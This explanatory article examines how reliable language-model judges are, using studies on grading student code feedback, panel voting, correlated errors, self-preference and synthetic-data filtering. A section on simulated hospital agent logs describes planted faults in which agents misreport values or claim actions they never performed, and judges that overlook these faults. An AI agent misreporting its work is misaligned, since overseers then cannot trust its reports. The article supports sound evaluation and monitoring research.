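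### The comments and the labels

The programs were 366 incorrect Python submissions from high-school students. Each of the 14 models corrected every program and wrote comments on particular lines to help the student. One program was supposed to swap two variables but contained the line "x, y = x, y", so a valid comment would tell the student to write "x, y = y, x". Many different comments can be valid, so no answer key could list them all.

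All 14 models then judged every comment, including their own, as valid or invalid. Each judge saw the assignment, the student's program, the test results and the writer's corrected program, but no feedback written by a person.

People labelled comments written by six models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen Coder Plus and DeepSeek V2.5. A comment was invalid if it suggested something incorrect or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. About 92% of the nearly 6,000 labelled comments were valid, ranging from 86.5% for GPT-4 to 95.4% for Claude 3 Opus.

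### Judges that accept nearly everything

Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but also accepted the fewest valid ones, 83.8%.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 grades 1,000 comments, of which 925 are valid. It accepts 888 valid comments and 56 invalid ones, so its raw score is 94.4%, only about two points above the true 92.5%. It agrees with the human labels on 90.7% of the comments, less than the 92.5% it would get by accepting every comment. If a school showed students only the comments this judge accepted, 6.0% of those comments would be invalid, compared with 7.5% without the judge.

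GPT-4o was much stricter on fire-safety law, where it rejected 97% of wrong answers, but that prompt included the official reply. The prompt in the Singapore study may have encouraged leniency. It presented the writer's corrected program as a teaching assistant's work and told the judge to compare the student's program with it. If the writer had misunderstood the student's program, its comment and correction would probably contain the same mistake and appear to support each other.

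A high chat ranking did not predict good judging. Jain and colleagues compared the judges' specificity with their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, which rise when people prefer a model's answers to another model's. Some highly rated models accepted most of the invalid comments. The newest judges in the study were from 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

### Majority votes, vetoes and a regression

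The researchers wanted to estimate what share of each writer's comments was valid. They compared methods by their largest error, in percentage points, on the six labelled writers.

| Method | Verdicts as returned | After repairing verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 | not reported |
| Majority vote (valid if 8 of 14 accept) | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| Veto (invalid if 4 of 14 reject) | 4.4 | 2.8 |
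| Regression with five labelled writers (average error) | 1.2 | little change |

The 17.6-point error was an underestimate, although most judges scored too high. One judge gave Qwen Coder Plus 75.2%, compared with 92.8% based on the human labels.

The majority vote did badly at first because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable, often because a judge had misquoted the comment or its line number. A comment needed eight acceptances, so a missing verdict had the same effect as a rejection. After the researchers recovered most of these verdicts with looser text matching, the majority vote's error fell from 14.8 to 4.8 points. The project's web page, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, compares the original 14.8 with 2.8 for the veto. This overstates the veto's advantage, because only the veto's figure uses the repaired verdicts.

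The veto was less affected by missing verdicts because it counts only actual rejections. However, the researchers chose the threshold of four using the same human labels they used to measure the error, so the error would probably be somewhat larger on new data.

The veto's error was also small largely because its mistakes cancelled out. It accepted 95.5% of valid comments but rejected only 30.9% of invalid ones, while the majority vote rejected 19.2%. Out of 1,000 comments, 925 of them valid, the veto would wrongly reject about 42 and wrongly accept about 52, giving a raw score of 93.5%. If only half the comments were valid and the error rates stayed the same, the raw score would be 82%, which is 32 points too high.

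The regression estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity together with each writer's true share of valid comments. It fits these values to how often each judge accepted each writer's comments, while keeping them close to the available human labels. Without labels, its largest error was 15.8 points. With human labels for one writer, it did about as well as the veto, and with labels for five, its average error on the writer left out was 1.2 points.

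That average isn't directly comparable with the worst-case figures for the other methods, but even the regression's worst result with five labelled writers was better than the veto's 4.4. The regression assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every writer. It also needs a lot of labelling, which took about 200 hours for five writers. It corrects only the total, so a teacher can't use it to find out which comments are wrong.

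### What independent judges would achieve

The effect of a voting rule is easiest to see with three judges that make independent errors and each have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60.

A majority rejects a wrong answer if all three judges reject it (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which gives a specificity of 0.648. If one rejection is enough, a wrong answer is accepted only when all three judges accept it, so specificity is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. But a right answer also needs all three judges to accept it, so sensitivity falls to 0.95³ = 0.857.

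| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | Raw score if true accuracy is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Majority of three | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 86% |
| Any single rejection | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 70% |

The veto is best at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its raw score is the furthest from the true score. A panel's raw score therefore needs correcting for the panel's error rates, as a single judge's does.

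A majority vote of lenient judges is also more lenient than each judge alone. If each of the three judges had a specificity of 0.25, as in the Singapore study, the majority's specificity would be only 0.16. Most judges accept most wrong answers, so the majority usually accepts them too.

Real panels do worse than this arithmetic predicts because their judges make some of the same errors. If 14 judges each had a specificity of 0.25 and erred independently, all of them would accept the same invalid comment about 2% of the time. Even with a specificity of 0.15, the figure would be about 10%. In the Singapore study it was 26%. No voting rule can reject a comment that every judge has accepted.

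### Ten judges worth three or four

Statisticians express this overlap as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, ten judges count as ten independent judges, and if r is 1, they count as one. The formula describes how much independent information the votes contain, but it doesn't by itself predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

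*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct label was the one that most of 100 people chose. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

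The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. One good judge may therefore be better than nine, although identifying the best one requires human labels.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges of this quality would almost never all be wrong together. The sample deliberately included many items that people disagreed on, so some of these errors were defensible readings. But the effective number of independent judges was also about two on RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot answers.

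The errors of newer, more accurate judges overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 RewardBench pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

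Some of that overlap could come from labeling mistakes in the dataset. If 3% of the labels were wrong, good judges would all appear to fail on those pairs, and those pairs would account for more than a third of their apparent errors.

Choosing judges from different companies did not help Hossain and colleagues much. On RewardBench, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language-model judges and another type of judge, called decision models, tended to be wrong on the same items, so combining them helped little.

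Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent, but a smaller panel can still be more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

Overlapping errors also make comparisons look more certain than they are. Ten judges grading 100 items produce 1,000 votes, but those votes are not independent. In one set of such samples, a test that treated the votes as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that treated each item as one observation.

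### Do judges favour their own answers?

Every model in the Singapore study also graded its own comments, so self-preference could have added to the leniency. Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge may choose its own answer simply for being better.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove this difficulty by comparing answers of equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 general requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each model then chose between its own answer and another model's, in both orders. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often each model consistently chose a given answer when neither answer was its own.

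Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders 74% of the time, 31 points above its baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time, 23 points below its baseline. Models that wrote better answers or were better at recognising a clearly superior one were not reliably less biased.

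The researchers had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This lowered self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased models.

These results depend on the paired answers being equally good. The two scoring models agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.66), and their ratings of which answers were equal matched human groupings about 80% of the time on deliberately difficult cases. A judge might also prefer any answer written in a style like its own, whoever wrote it. Because the scores covered general quality, the study is weak evidence about how judges treat their own factual errors.

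Results are more favourable on tasks with checkable answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges on mathematics, factual questions and code, using pairs in which only one answer was right. When the two strongest judges chose their own answer to a maths problem, it was the right one 95% to 97% of the time.

The same strong judges did badly when their own answer was wrong. Qwen 2.5 72B, the most accurate model on these tasks, preferred its own wrong answer 86% of the time on maths and 73% on factual questions. The judges made fewer such mistakes when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

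Even this isn't clear evidence of bias because, as with the finance questions, the judge may be unable to recognise a wrong answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. Where a judge had answered wrongly, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how strongly the judge preferred the replacement.

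Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. The judge would have shown the rest towards another model's mistake too. Some models did still prefer their own answers on some tasks. On factual questions that Qwen 2.5 72B had got wrong, it gave its own answer a 62% chance of being the better one, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

In factual grading, most apparent self-preference is probably a failure to recognise an error. Switching to another company's model will help only if that model recognises the error, and the overlap between judges makes this less likely.

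### Adding a checker that isn't a language model

Simple rules written in code can catch errors that a panel of judges misses. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 faults in logs of AI agents working in a simulated hospital record system. An agent might look up a patient's potassium level and then order a replacement dose. The eight kinds of fault included choosing the wrong patient, multiplying a dose by ten and skipping a required laboratory test.

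Six open-weight models judged each record, first seeing only the task and the agent's final answer. With only that information, they flagged 56% of the correct records and couldn't tell faulty records from correct ones. When they also saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the hospital system's responses, they flagged faulty records 75 percentage points more often than correct ones. The gap was 81 points for the best single judge and about 85 for all six combined. Ghafouri attributes the small gain from combining them to overlapping errors.

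The rule-based checker verified details such as the patient's identity, the dose and whether the agent had looked up the required test. The table shows the share of faults each method caught when the judges saw the full record.

| Fault | Average judge | Majority of judges | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong dose | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 99% | 100% | 30% |
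| Ignored test result | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Skipped test | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| Action reported but not done | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong medical code | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| All faults | 84% | 87% | 71% |

The checker caught fewer faults than the judges, but flagging a record whenever either the checker or a majority of the judges flagged it caught 97% of the faults. The two methods missed different kinds of faults. The majority caught every wrong medical code, all of which the checker missed, while the checker caught all the skipped tests and ignored results.

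Majority voting was weak again on misreported values, where the agent stated a number that contradicted the hospital record. The majority caught only 35% of them, while the average judge caught 49%. For each of the other seven kinds of fault, either the checker or the majority caught every fault, so the two combined missed only misreported values, about a fifth of the 60 in the test. In 9 of 40 explanations that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge acknowledged the contradiction but still called the record safe.

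The 97% doesn't measure how often the combination would flag correct work. Individual judges flagged between 1% and 14% of the correct records, but the checker could not flag any of them because Ghafouri had selected only correct records that passed it. As a partial check, the checker flagged nine of 587 unaltered agent runs that the test's original grader had accepted. In those nine, the agent had rightly ordered no treatment but had never looked up the test result that justified the decision.

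## Using a judge to filter synthetic training data

Developers often train language models on synthetic data, which is written by other models, and use a judge to decide which examples to keep. Every wrong example the judge accepts enters the training set, however many correct ones it rejects. This differs from estimating how many examples are correct, where the two kinds of error partly cancel out.

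### How many errors get through

Suppose a share *a* of the items is correct. As a share of all the items, the judge keeps *a* × sensitivity that are correct and (1 − *a*) × (1 − specificity) that are incorrect. The error rate of the kept data is therefore:

error rate = (1 − *a*)(1 − specificity) / [*a* × sensitivity + (1 − *a*)(1 − specificity)]

Out of 1,000 items, the judge in the running example accepted 760 right ones and 80 wrong ones. As a filter, it would lower the share of wrong items from 20% to 9.5% (80/840) and discard 5% of the right items.

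The table shows how the result changes with worse data or a different judge. The lenient judge's specificity is slightly higher than that of most models on feedback about student programs, and the strict judge's error rates are the ones GPT-4o had on fire-safety law.

| Judge (sensitivity, specificity) | Kept data wrong, if 20% was wrong before | If 50% was wrong | If 80% was wrong | Right items discarded |
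|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (0.95, 0.60) | 9.5% | 29.6% | 62.7% | 5% |
| Lenient (0.95, 0.25) | 16.5% | 44.1% | 75.9% | 5% |
| Strict (0.85, 0.97) | 0.9% | 3.4% | 12.4% | 15% |

Filtering divides the number of wrong items per right item by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), whatever the quality of the data. For the judge in the example, this divisor is about 2.4. If 80% of the data is wrong, filtering reduces the number of wrong items per right item from 4 to 1.7, so most of the kept data is still wrong. Raising the judge's specificity from 0.60 to 0.80 would double the divisor, while raising its sensitivity from 0.95 to 1 would increase it by only 5%.

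A judge that is too strict to produce an accurate raw score can therefore still be useful as a filter, provided that developers can easily replace the correct items it rejects. The panel of three independent judges described earlier, in which any one judge could reject an answer, had the least accurate raw score. As a filter on the same data, it would leave an error rate of 1.8% among the items it kept, but it would also discard 14% of the correct items.

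Someone who knows the judge's error rates can calculate that about 80 of the 840 kept items are wrong, but not which 80, because the calculation uses only totals and all 840 items have the same verdict. Finding the wrong items takes new information, such as a manual review or a different kind of check. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026), a judge and a simpler heuristic program both checked records extracted from chemistry articles. The judge's verdict matched a manual review on 96 of 112 records. The 49 records that both the judge and the program accepted were all correct, although a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 6%.

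The surviving errors are also mostly the kinds that the judge tends to miss. Suppose that half of the 200 wrong items contain an invented fact and half leave out a necessary one, and the judge catches 80% of the inventions and 40% of the omissions. Its specificity is still 0.60, but 60 of the 80 surviving errors are omissions. Running the same judge again would remove few of them.

### Three judges of mathematics answers

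Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, trained Google's Gemma 2 27B to answer questions in several steps with a search engine or a calculator. The model generated its own training data by attempting each question five times. The set included 10,000 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, and 7,500 school maths problems from GSM8K.

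The researchers tried two filters, separately and together. The outcome filter kept an attempt if its final answer matched the answer key. The process filter kept an attempt if a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, without access to the key, rated every step as reasonable.

The researchers used one grading prompt per subject for both outcome filtering and scoring the trained models. To see which judge graded reliably with these prompts, they checked 100 verdicts from each judge by hand. Each judge had the answer key.

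| Judge | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | HotPotQA | 4% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | GSM8K | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 0% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GSM8K | 4% | 0% |

On maths, Gemma made only lenient errors and GPT-4o only strict ones. All of these errors involved units, even though the published prompt includes the rule that "10" and "$10" are equivalent. The researchers chose Gemini 1.5 Pro for maths despite its higher price, and used Gemma for most of the other scoring. *Synthetic Document Question Answering in Hungarian* (2025) also reports, without giving numbers, that GPT-4o marked answers more harshly than a person would.

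Goldie and colleagues don't make clear what these percentages are shares of. They call them false positive and false negative rates, which would normally make the 15% a share of the wrong answers. But they don't report how many of the answers were right, so the 15% could also be a share of all 100 verdicts.

The difference affects how many wrong answers a filter keeps. Gemma answered 65% of GSM8K questions correctly before training and up to 79% afterwards, so perhaps 30 of the 100 answers were wrong. If the 15% is a share of all verdicts, Gemma as the judge accepted 15 of those 30, and about 18% of the answers it kept were wrong. If the 15% is a share of the wrong answers, Gemma accepted four or five of them, and about 6% of the kept answers were wrong.

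A sample of 100 is also small. As shares of all verdicts, Gemma's 15% has a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 23%, and GPT-4o's 10% has one of about 6% to 17%. GPT-4o's zero is less certain than it looks because it is based only on the wrong answers in the sample. If there were 30 of them, a judge that accepts as many as 10% of wrong answers could accept none by chance. The sample is still large enough to show that the two judges erred in opposite directions. All three judges are from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

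For filtering alone, GPT-4o might have been a good choice, since it let through no wrong answers in the sample. But the answers it rejected mostly involved units, so such answers would have been underrepresented in the training data.

### Checking by computation

Software can do some of the checking in mathematics and programming. In *DataGen*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had a model write Python code to solve each maths problem it had generated. If the code's output differed from the model's original answer, they replaced the answer with the code's output.

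A theorem prover checks each step of an argument by formal rules. In *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation*, Leang, Hong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate solutions to maths problems into the language of the Lean prover. They compared Lean's verdicts with those of OpenAI's o1-mini, used as an ordinary judge, on 54 solutions that people had labelled.

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Wrong solutions among those kept |
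|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, with GPT-4o translating | 32 of 37 | 14 of 17 | 3 of 35 |
| o1-mini | 25 of 37 | 10 of 17 | 7 of 32 |

These counts assume that the published table has its two axes swapped, because otherwise the two methods would have different numbers of right and wrong solutions. If the table is correct as printed, 14% of the solutions Lean kept and 32% of those o1-mini kept were wrong, so Lean does better either way. The size of its advantage is uncertain because there were only 17 wrong solutions. Newer models are also much better at mathematics than o1-mini.

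Lean's checking is very reliable, so most of the mistakes probably come from the translation. If GPT-4o changes the meaning of a step, Lean will check the wrong statement. Questions that can't be translated also can't pass the filter, and 30% of 2,000 generated questions failed at this stage. Some of those were probably unclear, but dropping them all may also favour simple problems. To reduce this bias, the researchers returned Lean's error messages to GPT-4o for further attempts, which raised the share of translations that ran successfully from 60% to 87%.

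In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied such translation errors by having Claude Sonnet 4 plant 28 kinds of error in correct Lean statements, to create training data for a model that diagnoses bad translations. In one example, a theorem about the product of two functions became a statement about their sum. Of about 70,000 altered statements, 56,673 still compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as valid code. Compiling can therefore catch broken code, but it can't show that the code means the same thing as the original text.

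Claude Sonnet 4 then classified the errors again, and the researchers kept the 52,521 statements that passed this check. They read a random sample of 200 synthetic items and confirmed the error label on 196, or 98%. In a larger study, Lean experts made 240 judgments on each of four parts of the process and rated 78% of the planted errors and 86% of the second classifications as correct. The spot check covered only the error label, while the second classification also included the error's location, an explanation and a correction, which may explain its lower score. A training example with a correct label can therefore still contain mistakes in its other parts.

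The experts also assessed two judging tasks that the researchers used to score their finished model. The judge was right 85% of the time about whether two descriptions referred to the same faulty code, and 90% of the time about whether two corrected statements were equivalent. Overall accuracy isn't enough to predict how a judge would perform as a filter. If 80 of 100 items are right and a judge makes 15 mistakes, it may keep 65 right items and no wrong ones, or all 80 right items and 15 wrong ones. The kept data would have an error rate of 0% in the first case and 16% in the second.

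### Whether the remaining errors matter

The harm a wrong item does depends partly on the training method. Goldie and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. When each filter supplied the same number of attempts, the process filter alone gave the best results, even though it kept attempts with wrong final answers. Requiring a correct final answer usually produced a worse model than no filtering.

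With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate its examples, attempts that had passed both filters instead worked better than those that had passed only the process filter, though the training still left the model worse than before. A likely reason for the difference is that, in the reinforcement learning, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored each step separately, so the model could learn from a sensible search in a failed attempt without being rewarded for the wrong final answer. The judge's accuracy still mattered, because the method relied on a judge for every step. The hand audit covered only final answers, so the error rates of the step-by-step judging are unknown.

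Leang and colleagues also found a use for rejected items. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 82.4% on GSM8K before training. It scored 81.6% after training to imitate only the verified solutions, and 80.9% after training to imitate only the rejected ones. The best result, 83.8%, came from training it to imitate verified solutions and then to prefer a verified solution to a rejected one. These differences are all small for a test of 1,319 questions.

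In theory, a model can learn perfectly from imperfectly filtered data. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed a simple classifier trained on an unlimited number of examples, each with one of two labels. They proved that the classifier becomes fully accurate if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below this threshold:

threshold = 1 / [1 + (1 − specificity) / sensitivity]

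The threshold is the point at which half of the kept labels are wrong. It is 70% for the judge in the running example and 56% for the lenient judge in the first table. With unlimited data, the classifier learns whichever label is in the majority, so it learns the truth below the threshold and the exact opposite above it.

Real training sets are finite, and a judge often repeats the same kind of error, so correct examples may not outnumber wrong ones on a particular point. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses another simplified case, in which the filter is biased. Whether filtering helped in the short term depended on the amount of data, the filter's bias and how selective it was.

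Feng and colleagues also found that a stronger model isn't always a better filter. When Llama 2 wrote news summaries for training, using Llama 3 to select among them gave worse results than using Llama 2 itself.

### What to sample

Some developers check a filter only against another model. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), GLM-5.2 judged records of AI agents' work, keeping 2,871 and discarding 1,542. On a sample of 100 records, it agreed with GPT-6 Sol 91% of the time. Because judges often make the same errors, their agreement doesn't show how many of the kept records were right.

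Other developers have people read only the items that pass the filter. In *Dual Optimal* (2026), a graduate student found three types of error in 2.4% to 4.9% of accepted items. For *X-Coder* (2026), researchers read 150 synthetic programming tasks and found that 12.7% of the reference solutions were still wrong after automatic verification. The expected outputs of the tests had the same error rate, and 94% of those errors came from one type of task, which produced tests with empty expected outputs. The researchers then added a simple rule to remove such tasks.

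Reading the items a filter keeps gives the error rate of the training data directly, but it doesn't show how many good items the filter discarded. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) had people label 150 items before two judges filtered them, one after the other. Each item was a pair of customer-service conversations, one of which was meant to be better on a quality such as friendliness. The people agreed with the intended label on 73.3% of the pairs.

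The first judge discarded 36 pairs, which raised agreement among the rest to 84.2%. The second discarded another 10 but raised agreement only to 84.6%. These percentages imply that 14 of the first judge's 36 discards were good, as were 8 of the second judge's 10. Checking only the kept pairs would not have revealed that the second judge was removing mostly good data. The labels concern preferences, so these rates may not apply to factual errors.

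Labelling items before filtering gives a sample with the natural mix of kept and discarded items. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) did this with 50 items from each dataset. Both annotators accepted at least 88% of the items the filter kept, and the filter was generally stricter than they were. If a filter discards very little, such a sample will contain few discarded items.

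Cho and Lee (2026) avoided this problem in *RARE* by sampling equal numbers of kept and discarded items. They were building a test of search systems and used GPT-5 Nano to filter the facts, then the questions based on them.

| | Bad items among 120 kept | Good items among 120 discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 8 | 51 |
| Questions | 12 | 59 |

Nearly half of the discarded items were good. Cho and Lee accept this because a flawed question damages a test more than a missing one. They also report that the filter caught 90% of the bad facts in the sample (69 of 77), but this figure depends on their having sampled kept and discarded facts equally. If the filter discarded only 100 of every 1,000 facts, then at the sample's rates about 58 of those 100 would be bad, as would 60 of the 900 it kept, and it would have caught only 49% of the bad facts.

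Checking a filter therefore requires separate random samples of the kept and discarded items, plus the total number of each to weight the results correctly. The discarded sample should also be checked for patterns, since a filter that rejects correct answers because of their units, as GPT-4o did, changes what the training data covers.

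## What a check against human labels has to measure

Many published checks of a judge report only the share of items on which its verdict matches the human label. To measure how much this share leaves out, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three existing sets of answer pairs, using the labels that came with each set.

| Set | What the labels record | Pairs | Kappa, lowest to highest judge | Average gap between agreement and kappa |
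|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Which answer people preferred, with ties allowed | 2,391 | 0.38 to 0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | Which answer is objectively correct | 350 | 0.27 to 0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | Which answer the set's makers marked as better | 2,981 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10 points |

Only JudgeBench is a test of correctness. MT-Bench concerns preference, and RewardBench is closer to preference than to correctness.

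### Why kappa was so far below agreement

On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than its agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement. But if the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be only a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78 rather than the roughly 0.48 they report.

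Ties probably explain most of the difference, since the judges may choose a winner where people saw none. The agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. Suppose people call a fifth of the pairs ties, the judge never does, and it agrees with people on 85% of the rest. Over all the pairs, agreement is 68% and chance agreement is 40%, which gives a kappa of 0.47.

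The other two sets have a better and a worse answer in every pair. With two equally common labels, kappa is twice the agreement minus one, so the gap between agreement and kappa equals the judge's error rate. GPT-4o was wrong on 33% of JudgeBench pairs, and its gap there was 36 points. The gap was smaller on RewardBench mainly because the judges made fewer mistakes.

Plain agreement can overstate how reliable a judge is, since 67% on JudgeBench is only a third of the way from guessing to perfect. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can understate reliability when nearly all the labels are the same. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people rated machine-written reasoning about human-rights cases. They mostly agreed, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 to 0.14 because almost every rating was at the top of the scale. Reporting sensitivity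 and specificity separately avoids both problems.

### Rankings that change with the benchmark

Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. (The study's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its table of ranks shows 15.) GPT-4o fell from 8th to 18th, and MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three sets.

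Some of this movement means little, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench were only 0.006 apart in kappa on average, and small chance differences could move a judge several places. Norman and colleagues give no margins of error. But chance can't explain the pattern among OpenAI's models. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but stayed at 0.45 to 0.46 on MT-Bench. Someone who checked these judges only against human preferences would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-4o.

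### Repeatable verdicts that depend on the order

In measurement research, reliability means getting the same result again, and validity means measuring the right thing. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that people have adopted language-model judges faster than anyone has tested them for either.

Norman and colleagues measured reliability by giving a judge the same pairs of answers three to five times. They also showed each pair in both orders, so a judge that ignores order would choose the first answer half the time. Position bias is the difference between one half and the share of verdicts in which the judge chose the first answer. A bias of 0.192 means the judge favoured one position in about 69% of its verdicts.

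| Judge | Repeatability on MT-Bench (1 is perfect) | Position bias on MT-Bench | Verdicts that changed with the order, MT-Bench | Verdicts that changed with the order, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 19% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12% | 22% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 13% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 4% | 2% |

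Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study and also had the strongest position bias. A judge can be both, because one that always chose the first answer would give the same verdicts every time. A judge that grades single answers would also be perfectly repeatable if it accepted everything.

Position bias is an average, so it can be close to zero even when a judge often changes its verdict with the order. MiniMax M2.7 did so almost as often as Qwen, but its changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Some of them were probably random, since its verdicts were also less repeatable.

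Agreement between different judges is no better evidence of validity. The legal study concluded that its three language-model judges followed a shared pattern rather than the human ratings.

### The minimum protocol

Norman and colleagues turn their findings into five steps to take before using a judge:

1. **Report kappa or a similar measure beside plain agreement, and treat it as the main result.** This exposes a judge that does little better than chance, but kappa also changes with the mix of labels, so two kappas from different datasets aren't comparable.
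2. **Show every pair in both orders and report position bias.** The share of changed verdicts should go with it, since MiniMax M2.7 would look almost unbiased without it. This step doesn't apply to judges that grade one answer at a time.
3. **Repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, without reusing stored responses.** Some newer models don't let users set the temperature, in which case the test should use the same settings as the real grading.
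4. **Use at least two benchmarks, one of preference and one of correctness.** For someone grading facts, the preference benchmark adds little.
5. **If repeatability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10.** The study doesn't derive either threshold, and a judge with low repeatability can be biased too.

The protocol doesn't check for a preference for longer answers, because the judges' verdicts on MT-Bench were almost uncorrelated with length. That result is weak grounds for leaving out the check, since GPT-4o made many more mistakes in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* when the flawed answer was about twice as long. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) suggests also testing how a judge responds when there is no real difference to find, such as when two answers are identical.

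In the measurements behind the protocol, Norman and colleagues turned off or restricted reasoning in most of the models that have it, so the same models may be more accurate or less biased in ordinary use.

More seriously, the protocol doesn't require human labels for the data the judge will grade. If a judge can fall 15 places between two public benchmarks, its rank on either is a poor guide to how well it will grade a hospital's notes or a company's documents.

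A comparison with human labels also applies only to the judge that was tested. At MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, the share of responses that passed a factual-accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in one day because a supplier upgraded the model used as the judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examines the same problem in two families of models. Any change of judge requires a new comparison with human labels.

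### False alarms when errors are rare

JudgeBench has a wrong answer in every pair. A working product might give one wrong answer in a thousand, and then most of the answers that even a good judge flags will be correct. The table shows the results for 10,000 answers graded by a judge that catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 2% of right ones.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
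|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 of 2,000 | 160 of 8,000 | 92% |
| 2% | 180 of 200 | 196 of 9,800 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | 200 of 9,990 | 4% |

The last column, called precision, falls because there are fewer wrong answers to catch, while the number of right answers the judge can wrongly flag hardly changes.

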